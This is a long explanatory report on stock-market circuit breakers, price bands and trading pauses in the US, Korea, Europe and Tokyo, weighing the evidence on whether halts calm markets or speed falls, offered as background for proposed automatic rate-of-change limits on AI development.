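# Rate-of-change limits for AI: evidence from trading halts and the case for automatic brakes

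## What is a rate-of-change limit, and how does a trading halt work?

A rate-of-change limit is a rule that slows or stops an activity when a measured quantity changes faster than a set pace, whatever level that quantity has reached. The best-known kind is the circuit breaker, an automatic halt in trading after a large price move, which American stock exchanges adopted in 1988. In 2026 AI companies and researchers began to propose similar limits for AI, because the abilities of AI models, and the number of things people let them do unattended, can grow faster than anyone can check. Automatic brakes have barely been tried in AI, but stock markets have used them for nearly four decades, so markets are the natural place to look for evidence.

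### The parts of a limit

In its simplest form the test compares a quantity now with the same quantity a little earlier. Write x for the quantity, w for the length of the time window and θ for the threshold. The rule acts when

|x(t) − x(t − w)| > θ

or, where proportions matter more than absolute amounts, when that difference divided by x(t − w) exceeds θ. Quantity, window and threshold together make up the trigger. A trigger alone is only an alarm, though. A working limit also needs an action (a complete stop, called a halt, or just a slower pace), a duration, a perimeter, which is the set of people, venues or products that the limit covers, and a restart rule, which is the condition under which the activity may resume.

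For example, suppose a bank freezes a card once more than $1,000 has left the account within an hour, and unfreezes it when the customer confirms the payments by phone. The quantity is the money leaving the account, the window is an hour and the threshold is $1,000. The action is a halt, and the restart rule is the customer's confirmation. The perimeter is that one card, so a thief who has stolen two cards can keep using the other.

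The same customer probably has other kinds of limit too. A credit limit of $5,000 is a level cap, which stops the debt from passing a fixed amount, however slowly it grows. A cash machine that pays out at most $400 a day applies a throttle, which lets activity continue up to a set rate. A bank that blocks payments to a new recipient for the first 24 hours imposes a waiting period, which applies regardless of how fast money is moving. These rules fail in different ways. A thief who takes $900 an hour never triggers the freeze, so only the credit limit ends the theft. The freeze helps when a thief tries to take $4,900 in a minute, which the credit limit would allow.

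### The crash of 1987 and the first American rules

On Monday, 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. On the worst day of the 1929 crash, it had fallen 12.8 percent. President Reagan set up a commission under Nicholas Brady, whose report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) concluded that the fall was extraordinary for its speed, the volume of trading and the threat to the financial system.

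The commission described a cascade that began when bad news about the trade deficit and a tax bill pushed prices down. The drop set off selling by institutions that used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling mechanically as prices fall to cap losses. Other traders saw that more of this selling had to come, so they sold ahead of it, which lowered prices further and made the insurers sell more. Each seller had counted on finding buyers, but in the commission's words, "everyone showed up on the same side of the market at once." On the 19th, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures (contracts on the later value of a share index) worth another $2.8 billion of stock. Shares lost about $1 trillion in value in four trading days, although only 3 percent of all American shares changed hands.

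The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms asked for circuit breakers that would cover shares, options and futures together, because it regarded them as one market. It argued for setting the rules beforehand because trading had broken down in places in October 1987 even without planned halts. That still seems to me the hardest argument for critics of halts to answer.

The breakdowns amounted to unplanned halts. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges' own history of the rules, quotes the commission's preference for designed halts over the "unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure."

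Under the 1988 rule, the markets would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points below the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400 points. Those falls equalled 12 and 19 percent of the index at the time. The point thresholds stayed the same while the Dow nearly tripled. By late 1996, a fall of only 4.1 percent would have been enough for the 250-point halt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*.

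The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in January 1997, but nine months later this proved not to be enough. On 27 October, with Asian markets in turmoil, the Dow was down 350 points at 2:36 pm, and trading stopped for half an hour. After it resumed at 3:06, prices fell rapidly and reached the 550-point threshold at 3:30. Under the rules then in force, this closed the markets for the day, 30 minutes early. On 28 October the Dow fell another 2.6 percent by 10:06, then recovered and finished up 4.7 percent.

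Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, reconstructed both days in *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). They thought the 350-point threshold was far too low. It triggered a halt when the Dow was down 4.54 percent, a loss the index had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they found little sign that the market was running out of buyers. They called the half-hour halt "benign but of little utility." They were more concerned about the early close, because fear of it may have sped up selling in the last 24 minutes. In testimony the same year, the SEC concluded that "markets operate best when they are open" and that halts should be reserved for the very rare occasions when the system may be overloaded.

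The exchanges widened the thresholds and set them in percentages instead of points, so they no longer drifted as the index level changed. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes without reaching the new 10 percent threshold. The exchanges narrowed the thresholds again afterward.

| In force from | Fall that sets off a halt | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
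| 1988 | Dow down 250 or 400 points (then 12% or 19%) | 1 hour or 2 hours |
| July 1996 | Dow down 250 or 400 points | 30 or 60 minutes |
| January 1997 | Dow down 350 or 550 points (then about 5.4% or 8.5%) | 30 or 60 minutes |
| April 1998 | Dow down 10%, 20% or 30% | Up to 1 hour, up to 2 hours, or the rest of the day |
| 2012 | S&P 500 down 7%, 13% or 20% | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, or the rest of the day |

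The MWCB Working Group compares this history to a pendulum and concedes that "surgical precision" in setting the levels is not possible. That description is fair, since most of the changes responded to whatever had just gone wrong, and the choice of 7 percent rather than 10 was not based on any theory.

### The American rule today

The present rule uses the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. A central data processor receives the index's value every second and compares it with the previous day's close. A 7 percent fall before 3:25 pm stops trading in all American shares and share options for 15 minutes. If the fall later reaches 13 percent, also before 3:25, trading stops for another 15 minutes. A 20 percent fall at any time ends trading for the day. The 7 and 13 percent halts can each happen only once a day. During a halt, traders can generally still send and cancel orders, but the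 exchanges don't match them. When the halt ends, the exchange where a share has its main listing holds an auction to set its reopening price.

This rule only partly limits speed. It measures the fall since the previous day's close, so a 7 percent fall triggers a halt whether it takes five minutes or five hours. Because the measurement restarts each day, an index that lost 6 percent every day for ten days would be down by 46 percent without a halt.

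The measured quantity can also lag behind what it represents. Connault (2020), writing for the stock exchange IEX, examined an example from 9 March 2020, the first of four days that month when the 7 percent rule halted trading. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 had fallen more than 7 percent by about 9:10 am, before the market opened. But the official index uses each share's old price until that share trades, and some shares took minutes to open, so the halt did not come until 9:34:13.

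The halts also did not reach every market automatically. CME, the Chicago futures exchange, did not subscribe to the automatic feed, and its staff halted trading by hand when they heard the news on a conference call. In March 2020 that took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded during the delay. The delay matters because coordination among all share-related markets was one of an official working group's two principles for halts, according to the Chicago Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank. The other was that halts should be infrequent.

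South Korea has a rule similar to the American one, and it has halted trading often lately. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) gives thresholds of 8, 15 and 20 percent. The 8 percent halt on 28 July 2026 came after the fall had lasted more than a minute, a condition that screens out momentary dips. At each of the two lower thresholds, trading stops for 20 minutes, followed by a ten-minute auction. Korea also has a milder measure, the "sidecar", which temporarily restricts only program trading, the computer-driven buying and selling of baskets of shares. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported another halt on 29 July, as investors sold off shares in chip makers because of doubts about AI spending. Trading halted again on 6 November, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks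 suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

### Bands that move with the price

Since the Flash Crash, the United States has also had a rule for single shares that collapse on their own, which a market-wide halt does not address. This rule, called "limit up, limit down" (LULD), is a rate-of-change limit in the strict sense. Under the LULD Plan, the data processors average the price of a share's trades over the past five minutes and set a band around that average. The band is 5 percent either way for most large companies and 10 percent for most smaller ones, and no trade may take place outside it.

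If a large company's average share price is $25, its shares may trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the price falls slowly and the average drops to $24, the band moves to between $22.80 and $25.20, so a slow decline can continue all day without triggering a pause. But if the price drops suddenly and the lowest offer to sell reaches the bottom of the band, the share enters a "limit state". If buyers accept the offers at that price or sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, the main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it may extend by another five minutes.

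Most limit states end within those 15 seconds, without a pause. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025, or about one pause for every nine limit states. That is still an average of 43 pauses per trading day, about 65 percent of them in smaller companies. The market-wide rule, by contrast, stopped trading on only five days between 1988 and March 2021.

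A price band does not have to include a pause. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) covers the new overnight sessions on American exchanges, when there are few traders and prices can jump. From 9 pm to 4 am, trading venues must keep prices within about 20 percent of the evening's reference prices, with wider limits for low-priced shares and leveraged funds. If a share's price reaches the edge of the band, trading continues inside the band unless the main exchange decides a halt is necessary. The exchanges planned to start on 6 December 2026.

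### Auctions in Europe

When a price jumps, European exchanges mostly change how the share trades instead of stopping trading. Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, in *Managing Excess Volatility*, compared the Frankfurt and Madrid exchanges as they stood in 2017. Both used volatility interruptions, in which an unscheduled auction replaces continuous trading in the share. The auction gathers orders for a few minutes and then executes them at one price. While it gathers orders, the exchange displays the price and volume that would result if the auction ended at that moment.

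Each share had two thresholds. The dynamic threshold limited how far the price could move from the last trade, and the static threshold limited how far it could move from the last auction. The static threshold was useful because a price can move a long way in steps too small to trigger the dynamic one. Madrid published its thresholds, which were 1 to 8 percent for the dynamic and 4 to 10 percent for the static, while Frankfurt kept its own secret. The auction lasted at least two minutes in Frankfurt and five in Madrid, plus a random period of up to 30 seconds to make it hard to time an order for the last instant. Frankfurt could also extend the auction if the price was still far outside the permitted range.

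This design uses an auction because a complete stop may make matters worse, an argument Clapham and colleagues trace to a 1992 model by the economist Ananth Madhavan. Traders who already suspect that others know more than they do learn nothing while the market is shut, and may be reluctant to start trading again. An auction lets them see what others are willing to pay before anyone has to trade.

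### Tokyo, and nine minutes in Toyota

The Tokyo Stock Exchange goes further in the same direction. JPX, the group that owns the exchange, describes a mechanism called a special quote in its *Trading Rules of Domestic Stocks*. Suppose a share last traded at 1,000 yen and a buyer now bids 1,100, with no seller below that price. The permitted step at 1,000 yen is 30 yen, so the exchange holds back the trade and displays a quote of 1,030 to attract sellers. If none come forward, it raises the quote to 1,060 after three minutes, and so on until buyers and sellers meet. The pause ends as soon as enough orders arrive on the other side or the permitted range has widened far enough to reach the price.

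Because the steps are set in yen, their size in percent depends on the share price. A share at 999 yen has a step of 15 yen, or 1.5 percent, while a share at 1,000 yen has a step of 30 yen, or 3 percent. The old American thresholds, which were set in points, were arbitrary in the same way, but the Tokyo exchange resets the step as the share price changes, which keeps it roughly between 1.5 and 3 percent.

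Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, trace one such pause order by order. On 13 March 2020, as the pandemic drove down share prices, shares in nearly all the large Tokyo-listed companies in their data failed to open on time. Toyota had closed the day before at 6,309 yen. At 9:00 am, the orders that had built up overnight would have matched at 5,850 yen, a fall of 7.3 percent.

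The present JPX table gives a step of 100 yen for a share at that price, which fits the timings. At 9:00 the lowest permitted price was 6,209 yen, well above 5,850, so the exchange did not open trading in the share. It lowered the floor to 6,109 at 9:03 and to 6,009 at 9:06, but neither was low enough. Meanwhile, traders could send, change and cancel orders, and new buy orders were raising the price at which buy and sell orders would match. By the time the exchange lowered the floor to 5,909 at 9:09, the matching price had risen to 5,926, and Toyota opened there, 6.1 percent below the previous close.

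The buyers who arrived during those nine minutes raised the opening price by 76 yen. They probably shortened the wait too, because the floor would not have fallen to 5,850 until 9:12. A single case cannot show whether the price would have recovered just as well without a pause.

Toyota's delay was long by Tokyo standards. Kasahara and Yamada count 77,528 pauses at the morning opening among the 500 largest companies from 2014 to early 2021. These pauses occurred on about 9 percent of company-days and had a median length of three minutes. They are a routine part of finding a price in Tokyo, whereas the American market-wide halt is an emergency measure.

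### Two hopes and two fears

The designers of the American rule hoped first of all that a halt would give traders time to think. Connault quotes the regulatory papers of 1988, which describe an "enhanced opportunity to assess information" when prices move violently. A trader who knows why the price is falling may see no reason to sell. Connault also asks who does the thinking now that computers place most of the orders. A computer does not need 15 minutes to take part in an auction. In the data from March 2020, large batches of orders sometimes vanished together for no visible reason. This may have been people stepping in by hand, but Connault leaves it to traders to say whether the time was useful.

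The other hope is that a halt will give buyers time to arrive. In a cascade the sellers are already there, but people who would buy at the lower price may not have noticed it yet, or may not dare to bid while it is still falling. In the 1988 papers, the purpose of a halt was to give buying and selling time to come back into balance, and Toyota's opening is a small example of how that can happen.

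Critics, however, fear that traders who expect a halt will sell early and so bring it closer, which economists call the magnet effect. They also fear that a halt only moves the trouble to another market that is still open, or to the next hour or day. A pause does not remove anyone's reason for selling, and some economists who wrote after the 1987 crash argued that it merely postpones the price swings. Kasahara and Yamada point out that theory does not settle the disagreement. Good evidence is also hard to get because exchanges halt trading just when prices are most volatile, so a plain comparison of halted and unhalted shares makes halts look worse than they are.

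## Do markets calm down after a halt?

Simply comparing halted shares with unhalted ones overstates the harm halts do, while comparing the same share before and after a halt overstates the benefit. Halts are triggered when turbulence is near a peak, and trading usually calms down after a peak whether or not anyone intervenes.

To test the effect of a halt fairly, researchers would need to know how the same share would have behaved after the same shock without one. Nobody can observe that, so they compare it with a substitute, and the result can depend heavily on which substitute they choose. Two careful studies have reached opposite conclusions about how halts affect volatility (how much prices jump around).

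### Nasdaq with and without the rule

*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017; later version in the Journal of Financial Economics, 2019) compares trading pauses with similar price moves in the same shares before any pause rule existed. American exchanges introduced five-minute pauses for single shares in June 2010, at first for any share that moved 10 percent within five minutes. The moving price bands of the "limit up, limit down" rule began to replace that trigger in April 2013. Hautsch and Horvath found 1,513 pauses on Nasdaq up to June 2014 and kept the 195 that had enough trading on either side and no other pause within two hours. For comparison, they found 1,755 moves, about nine for each pause, between January 2009 and May 2010 in which the same shares moved more than 5 percent in five minutes in the same direction.

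Their method is called difference-in-differences. Write V for volatility and start the clock an hour before the event. The estimated effect of the pause at time t is then

[V(t) − V(0)] for the paused share − [V(t) − V(0)] for the matched move

The first bracket includes both the turbulence of the shock and the effect of the pause. Subtracting the second bracket, which should include only the turbulence of the shock, leaves the effect of the pause.

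Hautsch and Horvath call trading pauses "volatility amplifiers". Volatility was about twice as high after a pause as after a matched move without one, and it stayed high for about half an hour. Trading also cost more, because the bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest a seller will accept, was about 20 percent wider over the following hour.

Hautsch and Horvath also found evidence in favor of pauses. Orders still arrive during a pause, so they could calculate the price at which those orders would match at each moment. They compared this hypothetical price with the level at which the share later settled, defined as the first price it held for ten minutes without a clear trend. After a sharp rise with no pause, the price took about four minutes to reach that level. After one minute, the eventual move was still about 9 percent larger than the move so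 far. With a pause, the hypothetical price reached the level within a minute.

This improvement appeared only after rises. After sharp falls, prices reached their settling level almost at once with or without a pause, even though people mostly want halts for falls. The test also leaves out 37 of the 195 pauses because the price did not settle within the hour, and those may well have been the worst cases.

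The matching has a weakness too. A 5 percent move was enough to enter the comparison group, but before April 2013 the exchanges paused a share only after it moved 10 percent. The 195 pauses are spread fairly evenly across the four years, so most of them probably followed bigger shocks than many of the moves in the comparison group. More turbulence follows bigger shocks, which would make the pauses look worse than they were, though it is hard to tell by how much.

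### A natural experiment in Tokyo

Kasahara and Yamada compared shares under a single set of rules. The Tokyo exchange sets its limits in yen and raises them in steps, so a share that closed at 999 yen can open up to 1.5 percent lower without a pause, while one that closed at 1,000 yen can open up to 3 percent lower. Suppose both companies get equally bad news overnight, and the waiting orders would open each share 2 percent lower. The exchange pauses the 999-yen share and opens the other on time. This difference in treatment has nothing to do with the companies, so the pause is assigned almost at random.

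The estimate takes two steps. Across about 873,000 company-days from 2014 to early 2021, Kasahara and Yamada measured how the distance to the limit affected the chance of a pause at the morning opening. An extra percentage point of distance cut that chance by 8.3 percentage points. They then measured how the same distance affected volatility in the first half hour of trading. An extra percentage point raised the logarithm of volatility by 0.031, or about 3 percent. If the distance affects volatility only by making pauses more or less likely, the effect of a pause is the ratio of the two:

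0.031 ÷ (−0.083) ≈ −0.37

On the ordinary scale that is a factor of e^(−0.37), or about 0.69, so a pause lowered volatility by about 31 percent.

The benefit of a pause faded over the morning, but volatility was still about 10 percent lower in the half hour that began 90 minutes after the opening. A plain comparison in the same data, with the same allowances for company, date and earlier volatility, would suggest that pauses do harm, because it shows paused shares to be about 17 percent more volatile.

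Kasahara and Yamada also report that pauses narrowed the bid-ask spread by 7.6 hundredths of a percent of the share price, against an average spread of 17. This result is less secure than the one for volatility, because the smallest amount by which a price can change also depends on the share price in yen and directly affects the spread. Before Kasahara and Yamada allow for that, their method gives an impossible narrowing of 50 hundredths, almost three times the average spread. The volatility estimate depends much less on such adjustments, with a reduction of 31 percent with them and 42 percent without.

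Their order records also show that, by the time a paused share opened, an average of 14 percent of the move implied by the 9:00 orders had reversed. For Toyota on 13 March 2020, the figure was 17 percent. Most of the reversal came from new orders against the move, often at prices good enough to shift the matching price immediately. Less of it came from traders who had followed the move cancelling their orders. This supports the hope that a pause gives buyers time to arrive, although the reversal was a little weaker after falls (12 percent) than after rises (16 percent).

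The pauses did not make opening prices more accurate. Measured against that day's closing prices, the opening prices of paused shares were about as accurate as those of other shares. At 9:00 the paused shares' matching prices had been less accurate, probably because traders who expected a delay held back their orders until it was nearly over.

The size of the benefit also varied a great deal with the circumstances. The percentages below follow from Kasahara and Yamada's estimates.

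| Circumstance | Reduction in volatility when it applies | Reduction otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Few of the company's shares changed hands the day before | 37% | 27% |
| The share was to open lower | 24% | 37% |
| The share was among the most volatile tenth the day before | 23% | 33% |
| The whole market moved sharply overnight (top tenth of days) | 16% | 39% |
| The company had just published earnings or a new forecast | 6% | 31% |

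The earnings figure is the least precise of these, but the pattern makes sense. A pause helps most with a thinly traded share, where a few extra orders make a big difference, and much less when the whole market is moving or the company has just released real news.

### Why the two studies disagree

Hautsch and Horvath compare a market with a pause rule to one without, so their estimate captures everything the rule does to traders' behavior, including any nervousness when a pause looks likely. In Tokyo every share was under the same rule and every trader knew it, so Kasahara and Yamada measure only the effect of one more pause in a market already used to pauses. Both results could be right, because a rule might make traders more nervous in general while each pause, once the rule exists, does some good.

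The shocks also differed greatly in size. The Nasdaq pauses followed moves of roughly 5 or 10 percent within minutes during trading, while most of the Tokyo pauses followed gaps of a few percent at the morning auction. The Tokyo estimate strictly applies only to shares for which a slightly different step would have decided whether a pause happened, so it excludes the most violent mornings. Tokyo's pauses can also end as soon as enough orders arrive, whereas Nasdaq's lasted a fixed five minutes.

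Kasahara and Yamada further object that markets may have changed between the periods before and after the American rule, for example through the spread of high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Hautsch and Horvath had checked for this and found no significant difference in spreads, trading volume or volatility between the two periods. Their check weakens the objection but cannot rule out changes they did not measure. Kasahara and Yamada also suggest that the Nasdaq sample consists mainly of small companies. This probably explains less, because Hautsch and Horvath's filter tilted their sample slightly toward large ones.

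Evidence from Europe falls between the two. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, used another source of chance, the varying length of the auctions that follow a suspension. In data from July and August 2011, they found that suspensions may not improve trading in the suspended share but helped keep trouble from spreading to other shares when markets were falling. Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, found lower volatility but wider spreads after halts on European venues.

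The Nasdaq and Tokyo studies agree about what happens during the pause. In both markets, traders used it to place orders against the move, and they seem to have wanted those orders filled. Nasdaq traders normally cancel more than 80 percent of orders, but they canceled only about 70 percent of those they placed during pauses, and more than half of the pause orders remained when trading resumed. The studies disagree about the half hour after the pause. The Tokyo study's method is more convincing for that period, but its evidence comes from mild shocks. The Nasdaq study makes a weaker comparison, but in conditions closer to those that halts are meant for.

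### The four halts of March 2020

Market-wide halts are harder to study than single-share pauses because they are rare and stop every American share at once, leaving none trading as a comparison. Nearly all the modern American evidence comes from eight trading days at the start of the pandemic. The MWCB Working Group gives the times of the halts and the falls in the S&P 500, measured here from the previous close.

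| Date | Trading halted at | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

After each halt the index fell further below the 7 percent threshold. On 9 March it first recovered to a 5.5 percent loss, then fell again. On 16 March selling was so heavy that the halt came one second after the opening, before most of the 500 companies' shares had completed their opening auctions. The market reopened lower, recovered during the day and then dropped in the last 35 minutes, after President Trump said that the virus might not be under control until July or August. 18 March was the only halt day on which the index finished above the level at which trading had stopped.

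A working group of the exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator concluded that the halts "appear to have had the intended effect of calming volatility" and did no harm. The group, which had advisers from firms such as BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Morgan Stanley, was judging rules that its own members had written and ran.

The report's main evidence is that prices varied less from second to second after trading resumed. The comparison starts at a peak of turbulence, so it would probably have shown some calming even without a halt. For 16 March, the "before" period is a single second of trading. The report is also inconsistent about how much volatility fell. According to its analysis, volatility settled near the level for the whole turbulent period from late February to 1 May, and only exchange-traded funds came close to January levels. According to its conclusions, volatility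 in general returned to January levels, which is a much stronger claim.

The working group has stronger evidence that the halts worked mechanically. All of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped on time, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The opening and reopening auctions together attracted about as many shares as normal opening auctions had in January, so buyers and sellers did come back. This orderly stop and restart was an improvement on the disorderly breakdowns of 1987, even if the halts did not calm anyone.

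The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global industry group, reported in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* (2022) that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts. Its researchers compared trading before and after each halt, a method with the weakness already described. They also compared companies at the bottom of the S&P 500 with companies just outside it and found no difference, but both groups had stopped trading at the same moment, so this comparison can't show the effect of stopping.

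The effect on trading costs is also in some doubt. The underlying paper, *Circuit breakers and market quality*, reports in its abstract that trading costs fell, but Investment Executive reported that the same research found wider bid-ask spreads after the halts, because dealers wanted more protection against uncertainty. The two statements may refer to different measures of cost.

An independent study is less reassuring. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* (Li and Yao, 2023) applied a difference-in-differences method to detailed trading records of the four halts. Volatility and spreads rose immediately after reopening, as Hautsch and Horvath had found for single shares. But trading volume also rose, and traders bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Li and Yao conclude that the halts helped stabilize the market despite making conditions worse at first.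 Even with a good method, four halts driven by the same pandemic are too little evidence to settle much.

Researchers also disagree about the single-share pauses during the same crisis. Moise (2023) found that they disrupted trading and fragmented the market at a time of stress. Spatt (2023), a former chief economist of the SEC, pointed to Moise's other finding that prices reversed more often than they continued. Frequent reversals suggest that many of the price moves had gone too far.

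### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

The best case for a halt comes from a much shorter one, during the crash of 6 May 2010. Shares were already falling that day when an investment fund began to sell E-mini S&P 500 futures, which trade on CME. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) reconstructs the crash, using findings by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

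According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the fund's program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders absorbed the selling for some minutes, then began to sell as well, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Soon they were mostly trading contracts back and forth among themselves, so the market looked busy although few people wanted to hold what they bought. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded from trading records that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse.

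FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. Investors who were selling to reduce their holdings, including the fund, sold a net total of about 80,000, while investors who were buying to hold bought about 50,000. In the final half second, the contract fell 12.75 points, more than 1 percent of its value. It fell the last six of those points in five thousandths of a second, as stop orders (standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level) began to execute.

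At 2:45:28 CME's computers stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. This safeguard, called stop logic, acts when a chain of stop orders would otherwise push the price beyond a set range. As in other halts, traders could still send and cancel orders. Because no trades went through, the price could not fall and set off more stop orders, and the fast traders could not pass contracts along. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased and buyers had come back. The E-mini recovered first, followed by the main fund that tracks the S&P 500.

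CME Group (2010) credited the pause with "ultimately leading to the market rally", though CME has an obvious interest in that account. IFM (2011) points out that the pause came when the contract reached its low for the day. This timing is weaker evidence that the pause helped than it seems, because a safeguard triggered by extreme prices will often trigger near the lowest one. Nobody knows how prices would have moved over the next five seconds without the pause.

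The fund's program provides stronger evidence, because it kept selling until 2:51, well into the recovery. The change must therefore have been among buyers. This fits the idea that buyers were available at those prices and needed only a moment to appear.

The pause protected only the futures. Trading in many individual stocks was breaking down at around the same time. About 14 percent of securities fell more than 10 percent below their 2:40 prices, and a few traded at one cent.

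### A shortage of buyers, or bad news

A halt only gives traders more time, which helps when willing buyers exist but have had no chance to act, for example because machines are trading faster than people can think. In the Flash Crash, a five-second halt may have been enough. In Tokyo, halts of a few minutes brought in new orders, which helped most with shares that few people normally trade.

When the bad news is true, buyers stay away because the shares are worth less, and waiting doesn't change that. According to Hautsch and Horvath, the economist Lawrence Harris argued in the 1990s that halts can help if uninformed trading is driving the price but get in the way if traders are responding to new information. Earlier evidence from the New York Stock Exchange fits this. In a 1998 study that Hautsch and Horvath summarize, Bhattacharya and Spiegel looked at suspensions there between 1974 and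 1988. Prices usually kept moving in the same direction after suspensions prompted by news, but tended to turn back after those caused by an imbalance between buy and sell orders.

Markets fell in March 2020 mostly in response to real bad news. The pandemic was spreading and parts of the economy were shutting down, and a 15-minute halt could not change either. The halts may have made the fall in prices more orderly, but they didn't prevent it. The large one-day recoveries came on days without a halt. On 17 March, for instance, the S&P 500 gained 6 percent after the Federal Reserve announced new lending and the government backed direct payments to households.

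Real crashes often combine bad news with mechanical selling, as in 1987, when bad news started the fall and mechanical selling enlarged it. The right length of a halt depends on how much of the fall comes from each, which a price trigger does not measure. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of the regulators' advisory committee on the Flash Crash thought the five-second pause had worked well on 6 May, but warned that five seconds could be too short if a big news event moved the market.

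## Does the prospect of a halt speed up the fall?

The magnet effect is possible because traders know the threshold and can watch the index approach it. If enough of them sell early because they fear being locked in, their selling helps trigger the halt.

Suppose several pension funds each have to sell a large block of shares by the end of the day to pay their members. They would normally sell half in the morning and half in the afternoon, because a big order pushes the price down and smaller orders give more buyers time to arrive. But this morning the index has already fallen 6 percent, and trading will halt if the fall reaches 7 percent. A fund that waits until the afternoon may be unable to sell at all, so it sells everything now and accepts a worse price. The other funds reason the same way, and their combined selling takes the fall to 6.5 percent. A halt now looks more likely, so people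 with less urgent reasons to sell also sell early, and the fall reaches 7 percent.

Each fund in this example would have preferred to wait, and would have done so without the rule. None of them panics or misjudges what the shares are worth. In the cascade of 1987, by contrast, people sold because prices were falling and they expected more selling to follow. A real crash probably involves both motives, which makes the magnet effect hard to isolate.

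### The argument of 1994

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, developed the standard model of this idea. Jian, Zhu and colleagues summarize it in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. The model has two trading periods, and some traders have to trade for their own reasons, such as a need for cash. They split their orders between the periods if no halt is possible, but move trades into the first if a halt might cancel the second. This makes prices vary more and the market more likely to reach the threshold for a halt.

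Real markets rarely come near a halt threshold, so some economists have run laboratory experiments. *Stock market circuit breakers*, Subrahmanyam's review for the British government, cites an experiment by Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2001) with rules like those of the New York Stock Exchange. Participants traded faster as the price approached the trigger. In *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, Magnani and Munro (2018) set up a market in which investors feared a future shortage of cash and received news over time. Halts could make their trading worse when the news was of poor quality, since a pause to think is of little use without reliable information.

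The 1994 model assumes that people need to trade. It doesn't explain why people who could choose freely would want to hold fewer shares as a halt approached.

### Why borrowing shrinks near the threshold

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) built a model in which every trade follows from what investors own and believe. They later published a revised version with a fourth author, Hao Xing (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024). The figures here come from the 2017 draft.

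Two groups of investors trade a single share that stands for the whole market. The optimists, whose beliefs are correct, start the day with 90 percent of all wealth. The pessimists expect the share's underlying value to grow 2 percentage points a day less than it really will. So the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more of the share than their own money would pay for, which is called leverage. The underlying value has a daily volatility of 3 percent. If the price falls 5 percent from its opening level, the market closes for the rest of the day.

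While the market is open, the price P is a weighted average of what the share is worth to each group:

1/P = w₁/P₁ + w₂/P₂

Here P₁ and P₂ are the valuations of the optimists and the pessimists, and w₁ and w₂ are their shares of total wealth. At the moment the market closes, a different rule takes over:

P = the lower of P₁ and P₂

The switch happens because the optimists buy shares with borrowed money. A borrower has to be able to sell when the price drops, because a big enough drop costs more than the borrower owns. Nobody can sell while the market is shut, so the optimists repay all their loans just before it closes and keep only the shares they can pay for outright. The pessimists have to take the rest, and however few of them there are, they do so only at a price that looks right to them.

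For example, suppose the price reaches the threshold a quarter of the way through the day, when a share is worth $100 to the optimists and about $98.50 to the pessimists, who expect the rest of the day to go badly. By then, losses have reduced the optimists' portion of total wealth to about 80 percent. The price would be about $99.70 with no halt in prospect, but the prospect of one lowers it by 1.2 percent, to $98.50. Everyone can foresee this drop, so the optimists cut their borrowing earlier, and the price slides toward the pessimists' valuation as it nears the threshold.

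This slide raises volatility. Near the threshold, bad news lowers the price both because the share is worth less and because the closure is nearer. Without the rule, daily volatility in the model peaks at about 3.2 percent. With it, volatility at the threshold reaches 6 percent a quarter of the way through the day and 4.5 percent three-quarters of the way through, when a closure would be short.

A more volatile price is more likely to hit a nearby threshold within the next 10, 30 or 90 minutes, and Chen and colleagues define the magnet effect as this increase in probability. The rule also has a benefit, because it makes daily price ranges above 6.5 percent rarer, although it makes ranges of 4.5 to 6.5 percent more common.

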